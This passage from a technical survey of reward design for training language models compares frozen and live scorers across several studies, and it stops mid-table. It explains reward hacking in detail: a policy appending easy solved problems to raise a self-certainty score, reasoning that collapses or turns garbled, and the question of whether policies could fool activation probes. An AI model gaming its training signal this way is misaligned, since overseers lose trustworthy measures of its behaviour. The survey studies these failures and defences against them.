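As with the search agents, the main protection is grounding, because the target is real text. If drift makes the true next token more probable on new text, the network has improved at the task it is meant to learn. The thoughts could still turn into a code that helps the network predict but makes no sense to a reader. Hatamizadeh and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen thoughts by hand and found them grammatical and relevant to the text.

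RLP raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a set of math and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. After identical further training, the RLP model still led, 42.5 to 39.9. The reward never used these benchmarks, so the result is good evidence that the rewarded thoughts are useful. It shows little about resistance to reward hacking, because no run used a different model to score the thoughts. The runs also omitted the usual penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. In a separate comparison, adding that penalty lowered the average slightly, from 42.2 to about 41.4, so the network did not need it to stay stable.

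### A frozen scorer for thoughts about images

*Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (Jeon, Jeong et al., October 2026) used a frozen model for both parts of the reward. Its system, LARC, builds on BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images. Before drawing a picture, LARC alternates between writing words and taking latent steps. In a latent step, it feeds one of its internal vectors back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. People can't read these vectors, so they can't label them as good or bad.

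The researchers first trained the model on a million worked examples, gradually introducing the latent steps. They then froze a copy and used it to reward each thought during reinforcement learning:

$$r(c) = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, c) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a known target image and $c$ the thought, including its latent steps. Jeon and colleagues estimate the difference from prediction errors because the image generator does not output probabilities directly. They mix noise into the target image and measure the frozen copy's error in predicting the change that would turn the noise into the image. They do this with and without the thought, using the same noise both times. If the thought lowers the error from 0.40 to 0.37, the reward is 0.03.

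GRPO compares eight thoughts about the same prompt and image, so the second term largely cancels, as it does in RLP. The term is still useful here because each error estimate depends on randomly drawn noise, and subtracting an estimate made with the same noise removes some of the randomness.

Freezing matters more for the first term because the frozen copy is the model that takes the thought as input. Jeon and colleagues also leave the image generator unchanged during reinforcement learning and train only the part that produces the thoughts. The generator used for scoring therefore has the same weights as the one that produces the final image, so a thought that helps the scorer has a good chance of helping the finished system.

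Jeon and colleagues describe the average reward as mutual information, which is never negative. That description would be correct if the frozen copy's probabilities were exactly right for the images and thoughts it sees. But the thought comes from the prompt alone, so it can't add information about the target image. The reward measures whether the thought helps the frozen copy use the prompt, and the average can be negative if thoughts mislead the copy.

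On its own, this reward hardly improved the model. The latent steps within each thought became nearly identical, so Jeon and colleagues added a bonus for making them differ. In the table, GenEval and OneIG-Bench measure how well pictures match their prompts, and MIRA tests visual reasoning.

| Training | Similarity of latent steps | GenEval | OneIG-Bench | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | not reported | 0.83 | 0.81 | 9.7 |
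| Information gain alone | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 9.8 |
| With diversity bonus, weight 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 11.7 |
| With diversity bonus, weight 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 10.6 |

This collapse happened even with a frozen scorer, but it may not have been reward hacking. As with the collapse in Twenty Questions, a rising information-gain reward would suggest that the model was exploiting it, while a flat one would suggest that the signal was too weak to learn from. A weak signal is plausible because latent steps involve no random choice, so GRPO can reinforce them only through the words sampled around them.

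The diversity bonus depends only on how much the latent steps differ from one another, so the policy can earn it with differences that don't improve the picture. At a weight of 0.5, the steps were more varied than at 0.1, but all three scores were lower.

### Hiding the context from the scorer

In both RLP and LARC, the scorer reads the original context along with the thought. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward may therefore not depend on the reasoning. A scorer that makes ideal use of the context gives the target the same probability whatever the thought contains. Every thought then earns the same reward, so training does not favor one over another. Real scorers are not ideal, but a strong one may still rely mostly on the context.

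Rewarding only the final answer has a similar weakness. If the policy can predict the answer directly from the context, the reward doesn't depend on its reasoning, so the reasoning can end up having no effect on the answer.

In BOW, the policy reads the context and describes which words could plausibly come next. A frozen copy of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing open-weight model, then reads only this description. The reward is the probability it gives to the actual next token:

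$$r(c) = p_J(y \mid c),$$

where $J$ is the frozen scorer. The context can affect this reward only through what the policy writes down. Shen and colleagues give the example of a passage about Mary, who works in a hospital with patients and medical staff, that ends "Mary is a". A good description would say that a healthcare job probably comes next, perhaps "nurse" or "doctor".

*CIGPO*, the document-reading agent in the last section, hides the agent's own writing from the scorer. BOW can't do this, because its reward is meant to judge what the policy wrote. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) describes a third arrangement, in which a model reasons privately and a separate frozen scorer reads only what the model writes afterward. The stated reason is that rewarding the reasoning directly would steer its content and form toward what one scorer rates highly.

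BOW's restriction does not guarantee that the description contains any reasoning. Shen and colleagues deliberately let the policy repeat parts of the context because the scorer needs the relevant facts. A policy that copied out the whole passage would leave the predicting to the scorer and could still earn a good reward.

### Probability or log-probability

BOW's formula also favors overconfidence. Suppose the next word in passages like the one about Mary is "nurse" 60 percent of the time and "doctor" 40 percent. A description that leads the scorer to these probabilities gets an average reward of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, while one that raises the probability of "nurse" to 1 gets 0.60.

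With log-probability as the reward, the honest description scores higher, averaging −0.67, compared with −1.85 for a description that gives "nurse" 99 percent and "doctor" 1 percent. Shen and colleagues use log-probability when they prove that their reward favors descriptions that keep the context's predictive information, but they train on the plain probability.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares rewards based on the probability of a reference answer and finds that log-probability is the only one that works well in every setting. Plain probability fails on long answers because the chance of producing the exact text is close to zero. BOW mostly avoids this problem by predicting only one token, but the bias toward overconfidence remains.

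Shen and colleagues found that some descriptions shrank to a short list of words or a single favorite. A second version, BOW-Reg, therefore subtracts a penalty equal to 0.1 times the total difference between the probabilities the scorer gives after reading the description and those it gives after reading the original context. In the example, the penalty for a description that points only to "nurse" is 0.08, which cancels its advantage if the scorer's probabilities from the context are correct. If "nurse" were right 70 percent of the time, such a description would still earn more, 0.64 against 0.58, so the penalty should reduce overconfidence without eliminating it.

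People who compared descriptions of 150 passages saw a difference of this kind. They chose BOW-Reg as the best at covering the plausible words in 83 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the version without the penalty. But the version without the penalty more often matched the word they expected, by 81 percent to 41. (Ties allowed more than one model to win.)

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models recognize ambiguity in other tasks. SharedRef contains references that could point to more than one thing, and HoWN-Simple contains requests to define words with several meanings. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

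| Training | What the scorer reads | Correct on SharedRef | Only one meaning given on HoWN-Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 36.1% | 48.2% |
| Information-gain baseline | Context and thought | 15.4% | 61.1% |
| BOW without the penalty | Thought | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| BOW-Reg | Thought, and context for the penalty | 78.9% | 31.9% |

Shen and colleagues wrote their own simplified version of RLP as the information-gain baseline because the original code was not public. It uses a frozen copy of the starting policy for both probabilities, so it is closer to LARC's reward than to RLP's and does not test RLP's lag. Its results also show that a frozen scorer doesn't stop a model from settling on one meaning too early. On a LLaMA model, the same baseline left these scores almost unchanged.

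The poor results can't be attributed to the visible context alone, because the baseline also differs from BOW in using log-probability and, for the Qwen model, in which network does the scoring. BOW also helps mainly in ambiguous cases. Across ten general reasoning benchmarks, BOW-Reg averaged 70.8 percent on the Qwen model, compared with 69.7 percent for the untrained model.

### Frozen scorers against scorers that follow the policy

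None of the three projects tested a frozen reader of the thoughts against one that changes during training.

| System | Model that reads the thought | Alternatives tested |
|---|---|---|
| RLP, Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Live policy with stop-gradient | Four decay rates, for the baseline only |
| LARC, Jeon and colleagues | Frozen copy from after supervised training | None |
| BOW, Shen and colleagues | Frozen LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | Two other frozen models and a frozen scorer with sharper probabilities |

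Using alternative scorers in BOW raised its average score on the Qwen model by 0.3 to 1.2 points. One of them was a LLaMA model with a billion parameters, so this reward does not seem to need a large scorer or one from the policy's own family. The search agent TIPS, by contrast, did worse with a teacher from another family than with no teacher. BOW's training changed general reasoning scores only slightly, so these benchmarks may not be sensitive enough to reveal a bad scorer.

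*NOVER* (2025) provides some of the missing evidence. It rewards reasoning by how well a scorer can then predict a reference answer. When the scorer was not kept in sync with the policy, the policy produced overlong, garbled text in some runs. In others, it almost stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword, such as the subject of the question. *NOVER* classifies both failures as reward hacking and attributes them to a growing mismatch between the scorer and the policy. Synchronizing the two helped considerably, although garbled text still sometimes appeared. Training became stable only after further changes, including a reward for efficient reasoning and a rule that gave invalid outputs no reward.

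*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* found the opposite, with an F1 of 0.795 using a frozen scorer and 0.607 using the live policy as the scorer. The results may differ because the two papers score different kinds of text. *NOVER* scores the policy's own reasoning, whose style can change until a frozen scorer can no longer interpret it. The clarifying agent is rewarded based on the replies of a fixed simulated user, so the text remains familiar to a frozen scorer.

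## Reasoning models rewarded for confidence: a frozen scorer that was exploited

*NOVER*'s results suggested that a frozen scorer is most at risk when it reads text the policy has written. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They trained a model on math problems with confidence as its only reward, and compared a frozen scorer with a live one. The policy learned to exploit the frozen scorer after about 100 updates, while training with the live scorer stayed stable.

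### What self-certainty measures

Their method, Intuitor, needs no correct answers. The policy writes seven solutions to each problem, and GRPO compares them by a score called self-certainty. For a solution $o$ to a question $q$, this is

$$\text{SC}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p(j \mid q, o_{<i})\big).$$

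Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the solution, $V$ is the vocabulary, $U$ is the uniform distribution over $V$, and $p(j \mid q, o_{<i})$ is the probability the scorer gives to token $j$ at position $i$. The divergence is zero when the scorer gives every token the same probability, and it grows as the scorer concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

Self-certainty is not a form of information gain. It measures the model's certainty about the next token of its own solution, whereas information gain measures a belief about the answer. It also rewards average certainty over the whole text, so it doesn't telescope into the difference between a first and a last belief. It is ungrounded, because a confident wrong solution can score as well as a confident right one.

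It also differs from entropy because $U$ comes first in the divergence, so every token has equal weight and the score depends heavily on how little probability the scorer assigns to the unlikely ones. The four-box example shows the effect when the detector over box 1 beeps several times in a row. Both measures are in bits and compare the belief with one spread evenly over the boxes.

| Beeps | Probability of box 1 | Entropy reduction since the start | Divergence used in self-certainty |
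|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.72 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 1.96 | 5.14 |

Entropy reduction can't exceed 2 bits here, but the divergence has no upper limit. A scorer that already puts almost all its probability on one option can keep raising the divergence by making the other options even less probable.

Confidence was a useful reward in short runs. Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for GRPO with correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Intuitor scored 15.3 percent and ordinary GRPO scored 8.5 percent. The programming gain depended on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, without which Intuitor scored only 8.1 percent.

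### The same training with each scorer

For the comparison, Zhao and colleagues reduced the batch to 224 solutions per update, or 32 problems if each still had seven solutions. One run computed self-certainty with the fixed base model and the other with the current policy.

Around update 100, the policy trained with the frozen scorer began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Responses suddenly became much longer, and accuracy on validation problems collapsed. Neither change occurred in the run with the live scorer.

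Appending works because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose the frozen scorer's certainty averages 20 per token on a 300-token solution to a hard problem, and 28 per token on an easy problem and its solution.

| Response | Tokens | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Solution alone | 300 | 20 |
| Solution and one easy problem of 300 tokens | 600 | 24 |
| Solution and three easy problems | 1,200 | 26 |

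The solution is the same in every row. If the other six attempts in the group all score 20, the response that scores 24 has an advantage of 2.45. It would have the same advantage if it scored 20.1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Real attempts vary, so the added text has to raise the average enough to stand out from the other scores, but the increase doesn't need to be large in absolute terms.

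The penalty for moving away from the base model would do little to discourage the policy from adding an easy problem and its solution. The base model already assigns high probability to such text, so the penalty should be large only on the first few tokens of the addition, where the policy continues instead of stopping.

The collapse in accuracy may overstate the damage to the model's reasoning. A grader that takes the last answer in a response would grade the answer to the appended problem and mark the response wrong, even if the original solution was right. Zhao and colleagues don't separate this effect from a real loss of ability, but in either case the reward had stopped measuring what they wanted.

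### Why the live scorer may have escaped

Zhao and colleagues attribute the stable run to a reward that evolves with the policy. Their test supports the narrower claim that, in this setup, replacing the frozen scorer with the live one removed the exploit for as long as the run lasted. It doesn't identify the mechanism, and the comparison appears to rest on one run with each scorer.

One plausible explanation is that the live scorer grows more certain about ordinary solutions as the policy trains. Suppose its certainty on the 300-token solution rises from 20 to 27, while its certainty on easy text stays at 28. Appending an easy problem now raises the average from 27 to 27.5, a gain of 0.5 instead of 4, which normal variation between attempts could hide. With the frozen scorer, the solution's score stays at 20, so the gain from appending stays at 4 throughout training. If so, the live run avoided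 the exploit because scorer drift removed most of the gain from it. Scoring solutions and appended text separately at several points in training would test this.

The same paper also reports a case where a live scorer did not prevent this behavior. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training with Intuitor's original settings made this tendency stronger. Zhao and colleagues stabilized training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more solutions per problem. Their usual prompt for the 3B model also includes an instruction to stop immediately after answering. The live scorer was therefore probably not the only thing that kept the 3B model from appending problems.

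For larger training runs, Zhao and colleagues expect designers will need to update the scorer periodically or alternate between frozen and live scoring. This fits with the search agent TIPS, which did best when its scorer was refreshed about every 200 updates.

### Whether appending would raise a grounded reward

Zhao and colleagues did not test a grounded reward, but the formulas suggest that it would resist this exploit. One such reward is the rise in the log-probability of the true answer after the scorer reads the solution. Any averaging is over the tokens of the true answer, which the policy cannot change, so adding easy text to the solution doesn't dilute the hard part. A solved algebra exercise also shouldn't raise the probability that a good scorer assigns to 12 as the answer to a geometry problem.

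A smaller loophole could remain because a base model may not predict the expected answer format, and a response could demonstrate it by appending an example. If the example raised the probability of the correctly formatted answer from 0.05 to 0.2, the response would earn 2 bits without any progress on the problem. As with memorized answers, only a frozen scorer would keep giving the full 2 bits. Including the format in the scorer's original prompt would remove most of the gain, whether or not the scorer is frozen.

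Grounding removes the direct reward for being certain about something irrelevant, but it doesn't stop every exploit of this type, as the garbled reasoning in *NOVER* showed.

### Using certainty as a loss

Intuitor applies stop-gradient to its reward. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues instead used negative self-certainty as the loss, so the derivative passed through the scorer. This trains on only the scorer term of the gradient in the first section.

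Accuracy rose at first, and then the model collapsed. The loss falls whenever the model makes its next-token predictions sharper on any text, whether or not the solution is correct. This is good evidence that the scorer term is dangerous when the reward is ungrounded. The same kind of term helped in the answer-grading system *REAL* because the true scores were known.

Stop-gradient was not enough to protect other confidence rewards. The same appendix reports several that also used GRPO and a live scorer.

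| Live reward | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy of the next token | Qwen2.5-1.5B | After a few updates, the model repeated one character for every prompt |
| Negative entropy of the next token | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy peaked near Intuitor's, then declined steadily while responses grew longer |
| Log-probability of the whole response | Qwen2.5-3B | Responses shrank rapidly and accuracy fell |
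| Average log-probability per token | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Responses became too long and performance degraded |

Response length explains the last two rows. Each added token lowers a response's total log-probability or leaves it unchanged, so short responses score higher. Averaging over tokens removes that bias but lets the model raise its score by adding predictable text, much as the policy did with the frozen scorer. These failures all happened with live scorers, so updating the scorer with the policy does not always protect it against misleading inputs.

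### Live confidence rewards in longer training

Intuitor's main runs on MATH lasted only 58 updates for the smaller models and 117 for the larger ones. Researchers who trained for longer found that live confidence rewards usually fail too.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards that need no correct answers. Its main example is majority voting, which rewards a solution if its answer matches the most common one among the policy's attempts. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems. At first, majority voting did as well as training with the correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

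The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of attempts and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Nearly all settings eventually degraded, and even the most stable collapsed at around 1,000 updates. Self-certainty was one of the slowest rewards to degrade. It did not collapse within one pass through the data (about 260 updates), but it improved the model very little in that time.

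He and colleagues explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training amplifies whatever the model already prefers. For majority voting, let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The policy that best satisfies the current reward has a new probability of

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84, and so on toward 1, whether or not the answer is correct. A real update moves only part of the way, but on one problem the researchers tracked, the majority answer still went from 12.7 to 99.8 percent in 50 updates.

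Their proof of convergence covers majority voting and assumes that the majority answer stays the same. They note that self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because a response that is more probable under the model doesn't always have higher self-certainty.

In another experiment, they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, this time with an entropy-based reward. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right, or the reverse, on only three. On the other 22, it became more confident in its original answer. This sharpening can still help on average if the model tends to be more confident when it is correct, which would explain the early gains.

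Collapse also depended on the size of the training set. With majority voting and 600 updates, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behavior on those problems without changing it more broadly.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested self-certainty itself over long training runs, and performance collapsed in every setting. This is compatible with the slow degradation that He and colleagues observed, since their self-certainty runs may have ended too early to show a collapse.

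*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how self-certainty fails. Two of the researchers, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, had also worked on Intuitor. The team used 6,753 programming problems to train a 1.5B model that writes long chains of reasoning, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded programs for passing tests, reached 15.4 percent on LiveCodeBench after 100 updates. With self-certainty as the reward, the score fell to 9.3 percent by update 200.

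In this case, responses became shorter. Under self-certainty and three similar rewards, the average length fell from about 7,300 tokens at update 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at update 100, while under ordinary GRPO it was still about 5,300. This happened because removing difficult text raises the average certainty, just as adding easy text did with the appended problem, though neither helps to solve the original problem. Suppose a response has 7,000 tokens of hesitant reasoning with a certainty of 22 and 700 tokens of code with a certainty of 30. Its average certainty is 22.7, and leaving out the reasoning raises it to 30.

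Longer training also made the reward less informative. On MATH, Zhao and colleagues had found that self-certainty distinguished right answers from wrong ones better after Intuitor than after ordinary GRPO. Jin and colleagues found the opposite on programming problems at update 105. Self-certainty had risen for both right and wrong programs, and the scores of the two groups overlapped more. An equal increase for every attempt does not affect GRPO, but GRPO cannot recover a difference between right and wrong attempts that has largely disappeared.

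Some of the damage persisted after the researchers switched to a reward based on real tests. They trained checkpoints from the self-certainty run for 40 more updates with this reward. The checkpoint from update 50 reached 15.1 percent, about the same as ordinary GRPO from the start, but the one from update 105 reached only 12.0 percent. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend using confidence rewards only early in training, if at all.

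Rewarding confidence early in training may even help in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained one model with Intuitor for one pass through MATH and with GRPO for the next. It scored 67.2 percent on the test problems, compared with 64.4 percent after two passes of GRPO alone. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without correct answers works.

### Fixed reward models and fixed labels

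The exploit Zhao and colleagues found with the frozen scorer is an example of reward-model over-optimization. In RLHF, developers often keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy to score higher. The score only approximates what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough can find responses where the approximation fails. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how this problem scales, and Zhao and colleagues cite their work as background to the frozen-scorer test.

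Later experiments have found the same problem when a general-purpose language model does the scoring. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the score that a policy trains on with the judgment of a separate panel of models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training scorer, the reward rose sharply on medical and scientific questions, while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged the policy to have newly satisfied on the medical questions, the panel disagreed on about 39 percent at first and about 64 percent by the end. The pattern was similar for policies of three sizes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) also describes a policy that exploited a frozen reward model in simulated control, in a single training run.

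One possible defense is to trust the scorer less on unfamiliar inputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for systems that sample many responses and keep the one with the highest score. A small network learns to predict the frozen reward model's internal activations on typical responses. When its predictions are poor, the response is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so the method lowers the response's score. This might miss an appended math problem, because each part of the response would look ordinary even though the combination is odd.

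A stronger defense is to keep the policy from writing anything the frozen model will score. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) does this with a version of majority voting. Before training, the fixed base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem several times, and the researchers stored its most common answer as the label. They then rewarded the policy for matching the label. This made training significantly more stable than taking new votes from the changing policy, and performance was comparable.

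Freezing helped in that experiment and failed in Intuitor's because the frozen model had different inputs. Intuitor's scorer took every solution the policy wrote as input, so the policy could raise its reward by adding text. The stored labels came from the problems alone, so the policy could not raise its reward by padding its solutions with easier problems, though it could still learn wrong answers from incorrect labels.

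## Rewards read from the activations or beliefs of a frozen copy

A reward that judges the policy's own text can't rely on stored labels. Two systems from 2026 use rewards of this kind, and both score the text with an earlier copy of the model being trained. RLFR rewards a chatbot for fixing its own false claims, and EDIT-RL rewards an exam-marking model for reasoning that stays close to the correct mark.

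Neither reward is an exploration bonus, because the policy doesn't earn it by gathering information, but both systems provide evidence about freezing. Each reward depends on an internal estimate that training could alter if the scorer were live, so each team froze the scorer. The policy still writes the text that the scorer reads, so it could still produce misleading inputs.

### Probes that detect false claims

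A language model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it reads or writes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers, such as whether a claim in the text is true. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire used probes as a reward to reduce hallucinations, which are claims without factual support. They call this method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

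The trained model was Gemma-3-12B-IT. To get data for the probes, the researchers had Gemma write about 77,000 long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, extracted about 5 million claims from these answers, checked them by web search and found 23 percent unsupported. Gemma then tried to correct the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. The probes were trained to predict Gemini's verdicts.

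Each round of reinforcement learning goes as follows.

1. The policy writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer. One probe locates the factual claims, and another estimates the probability that each is unsupported. Claims that reach 0.7 may go on to the next step.
3. In a separate context, the policy writes 32 responses to each of these claims. A response can keep the claim, correct it, or retract it without offering a replacement.
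4. The frozen copy reads each response, and a third or fourth probe, one for corrections and one for retractions, estimates the probability that the repair succeeded. This estimate is the basis of the reward.

The reward is ungrounded because nothing in this loop looks up the truth, so Prasad and colleagues add safeguards. The original Gemma, prompted as a judge, checks whether each response is readable and specific. Unreadable responses earn −0.2 and vague ones earn nothing. The policy also gains nothing by pushing the probe's estimate above 0.95.

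Retractions are easier than corrections, so they receive a smaller reward. With an estimate of 0.8, a correction receives 0.8 and a retraction at most 0.52. A further deduction grows when retractions become too common. The table shows Gemini's verdicts at three points in training, averaged over three seeds, when the policy writes a single response to each flagged claim.

| Update | Unsupported claims corrected | Unsupported claims properly retracted | True claims left alone after a false alarm |
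|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

By update 60, the policy had mostly learned to retract. The growing deduction then made corrections worthwhile.

The last column shows a fault in the reward formula, which gives no positive reward for keeping a claim, even a true one. As a result, the trained policy corrected or retracted every true claim that the probes flagged by mistake. Freezing the scorer neither causes nor prevents this. The damage was limited because the probes made only about one false detection per answer, compared with more than nine correct ones.

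### The hallucination result

On test questions, the original Gemma made an average of 17.5 unsupported claims per answer, and the trained policy made 15.8 on its own. When the system inserted the policy's repairs into the answer as it was being written, the number fell to 9.6, because the text after a repair contained fewer errors. The repairs also resolved a net 2.2 of those claims, counting each unnecessary change to a true claim as a new error. That left 7.4 unsupported claims per answer, 58 percent fewer than the original Gemma made.

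Much of this reduction doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted repairs, had a reduction of about 31 percent. Supervised training on the graded repairs raised this to 39 percent in a single run. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the remaining difference, and choosing the best of 32 repairs adds a little more.

### Checks for exploitation

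The number of claims per answer hardly changed, from 63.6 to 63.4, so the policy did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9 percent of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. The largest drop was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.2 to 67.2.

The best evidence against exploitation is that Gemini, which searched the web for each verdict, judged 17 percent of repairs successful before training and 52 percent after. The policy never trained directly on those verdicts. But the probes were trained on Gemini's earlier verdicts, so a policy that exploited one of Gemini's consistent mistakes would have looked successful to both the probes and Gemini. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand for such mistakes.

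Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained policy's own activations. They used the probes to choose among 32 repairs, reading the activations first from the policy and then from the frozen copy. The success rate was about 55 percent either way.

Goodfire's post about the work, *Features as Rewards*, concludes from this that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't support that comparison, because the reward came from the frozen copy and the policy could not have gained any reward by changing its own activations. The result does show that ordinary training left the activations readable, which is useful for monitoring the model afterward. Testing whether a policy would learn to evade live probes would require training a policy against them.

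The paper's claims are more cautious than the post's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier than fooling the frozen probes in this case, but that further optimization could change this.

Asking Gemma to rate repairs worked much worse than scoring them with probes on the same model. When the researchers had Gemma rate repairs from 1 to 10 and chose the highest-rated of 256, 22 percent succeeded, compared with 34 percent when they used the probes to choose. In an earlier version of the project, a policy hallucinated more after it was trained on Gemma's ratings. The researchers attribute this to Gemma's poor ability to tell good repairs from bad ones.

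### EDIT-RL and the belief about the correct mark

Wu and colleagues' exam marker has a grounded reward because the researchers know the mark each student's answer should get. They first trained Qwen3-8B on examples of repaired reasoning, then froze a copy and began reinforcement learning, which they call EDIT-RL.

After each step of the policy's reasoning, they append the words that normally introduce the final mark and read the probability that the frozen copy gives to each possible mark. Let $\hat m_k$ be the average mark under these probabilities after step $k$, $m^*$ the correct mark, $M$ the maximum mark and $T$ the number of steps. The belief penalty is

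$$r_{\text{belief}} = -\frac{1}{M\,T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ |\hat m_k - m^*| - \beta\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a tolerance of 0.5 or 0.75 marks that leaves room for harmless exploration. The total reward adds a small multiple of this penalty to a score for how close the final mark is.

Suppose a student deserves 3 marks out of 4, and the frozen copy's average marks at five steps are 2.5, 2.5, 1.25, 2.75 and 3. With a tolerance of 0.75, only the third step incurs a penalty. Its average is 1.75 marks from the deserved mark, which exceeds the tolerance by 1, so the belief penalty is −1/20.

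Wu and colleagues argue that with a live scorer, training could reduce the penalty by shifting the belief readout instead of improving the marking. Grounding limits this but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the correct mark is 1 or 3 equally often, and halfway through its reasoning the marker is confident of the wrong mark half the time. Its average excess at that step is 0.625 marks. If the readout drifted until it always gave 2 at that step, the excess would fall to 0.25 marks, although the marking would be no better.

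### What a divergence of 0.026 shows

A frozen readout could also become a poor guide to what the policy believes. To check, Wu and colleagues took 200 marking attempts on test answers and compared the frozen copy's beliefs with the trained policy's after every step. The mean KL divergence was 0.026, compared with 0.064 for a policy trained from the same starting point with plain GRPO and no belief penalty, and the gap grew toward the end of the reasoning.

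Both differences are small. Measured in nats, a divergence of 0.026 is about the size of a shift from an even split between two marks to 61 and 39 percent, and 0.064 is about the size of a shift to 68 and 32 percent. If the two marks are adjacent, the first shift moves the average mark by 0.11, well within the tolerance. Because these divergences are means, a few individual disagreements could still be larger.

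Despite this closeness, the policy may still have exploited the frozen scorer. If the policy writes "this answer clearly earns 3 marks" before it has checked the student's work, both models receive that sentence as input and are likely to move toward 3. The divergence between them then stays small even though neither has any new evidence.

The reward may also partly explain why the policy is close to the frozen copy. EDIT-RL rewards reasoning that brings the frozen copy's belief close to the correct mark. If the policy is also nearly certain of that mark, the two beliefs cannot differ much.

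The plain GRPO run gives a rough idea of how far beliefs drift as a side effect of learning to mark, but not how far they would drift if the reward came from a live readout.

Freezing the scorer also can't stop the policy from exploiting the formula. Because the penalty is an average over steps, the policy can dilute one bad step by adding good ones, much as Intuitor's policy diluted a hard problem with easy text. In the example above, five more steps at the correct mark would halve the penalty. Wu and colleagues keep the penalty's weight small enough that a correct final mark always earns more than an incorrect one. But when every attempt in a group gives the same mark, only the belief penalty distinguishes them.

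The marking results show no sign that this did serious harm. Across three seeds, adding the belief penalty to GRPO raised agreement with examiners on unseen biology questions by 0.021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.011 to 0.030), to 0.580, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the biology test covered only two questions, each with many student answers. On history questions, the gain was 0.012 and could be due to chance.

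Wu and colleagues also tested whether the marker follows the mark scheme, by editing the scheme and checking whether the marks changed by the right amount. The average error fell from 0.412 for the original model to 0.285 after the supervised stage, then rose to 0.297 after EDIT-RL. The belief reward therefore undid little of the improvement from the supervised stage.

### A probe reward that failed

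*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports a much worse result with a probe as the reward. This Stanford course project used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the Countdown task. The model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once.

Their probe reads the model's activations at the end of its reasoning, just before it answers, and estimates the probability that the answer will be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the probe ranks the correct one higher about 98 percent of the time. Choosing the attempt with the highest estimate out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 percent.

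The researchers then made the probe's estimate the only reward and trained for 100 updates. One run started from a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning, and the other from a model with only supervised training. An exact checker recorded the true results without affecting the reward.

| Update | Probe's estimate, first run | Checker's score, first run | Probe's estimate, second run | Checker's score, second run |
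|---|---|---|---|---|
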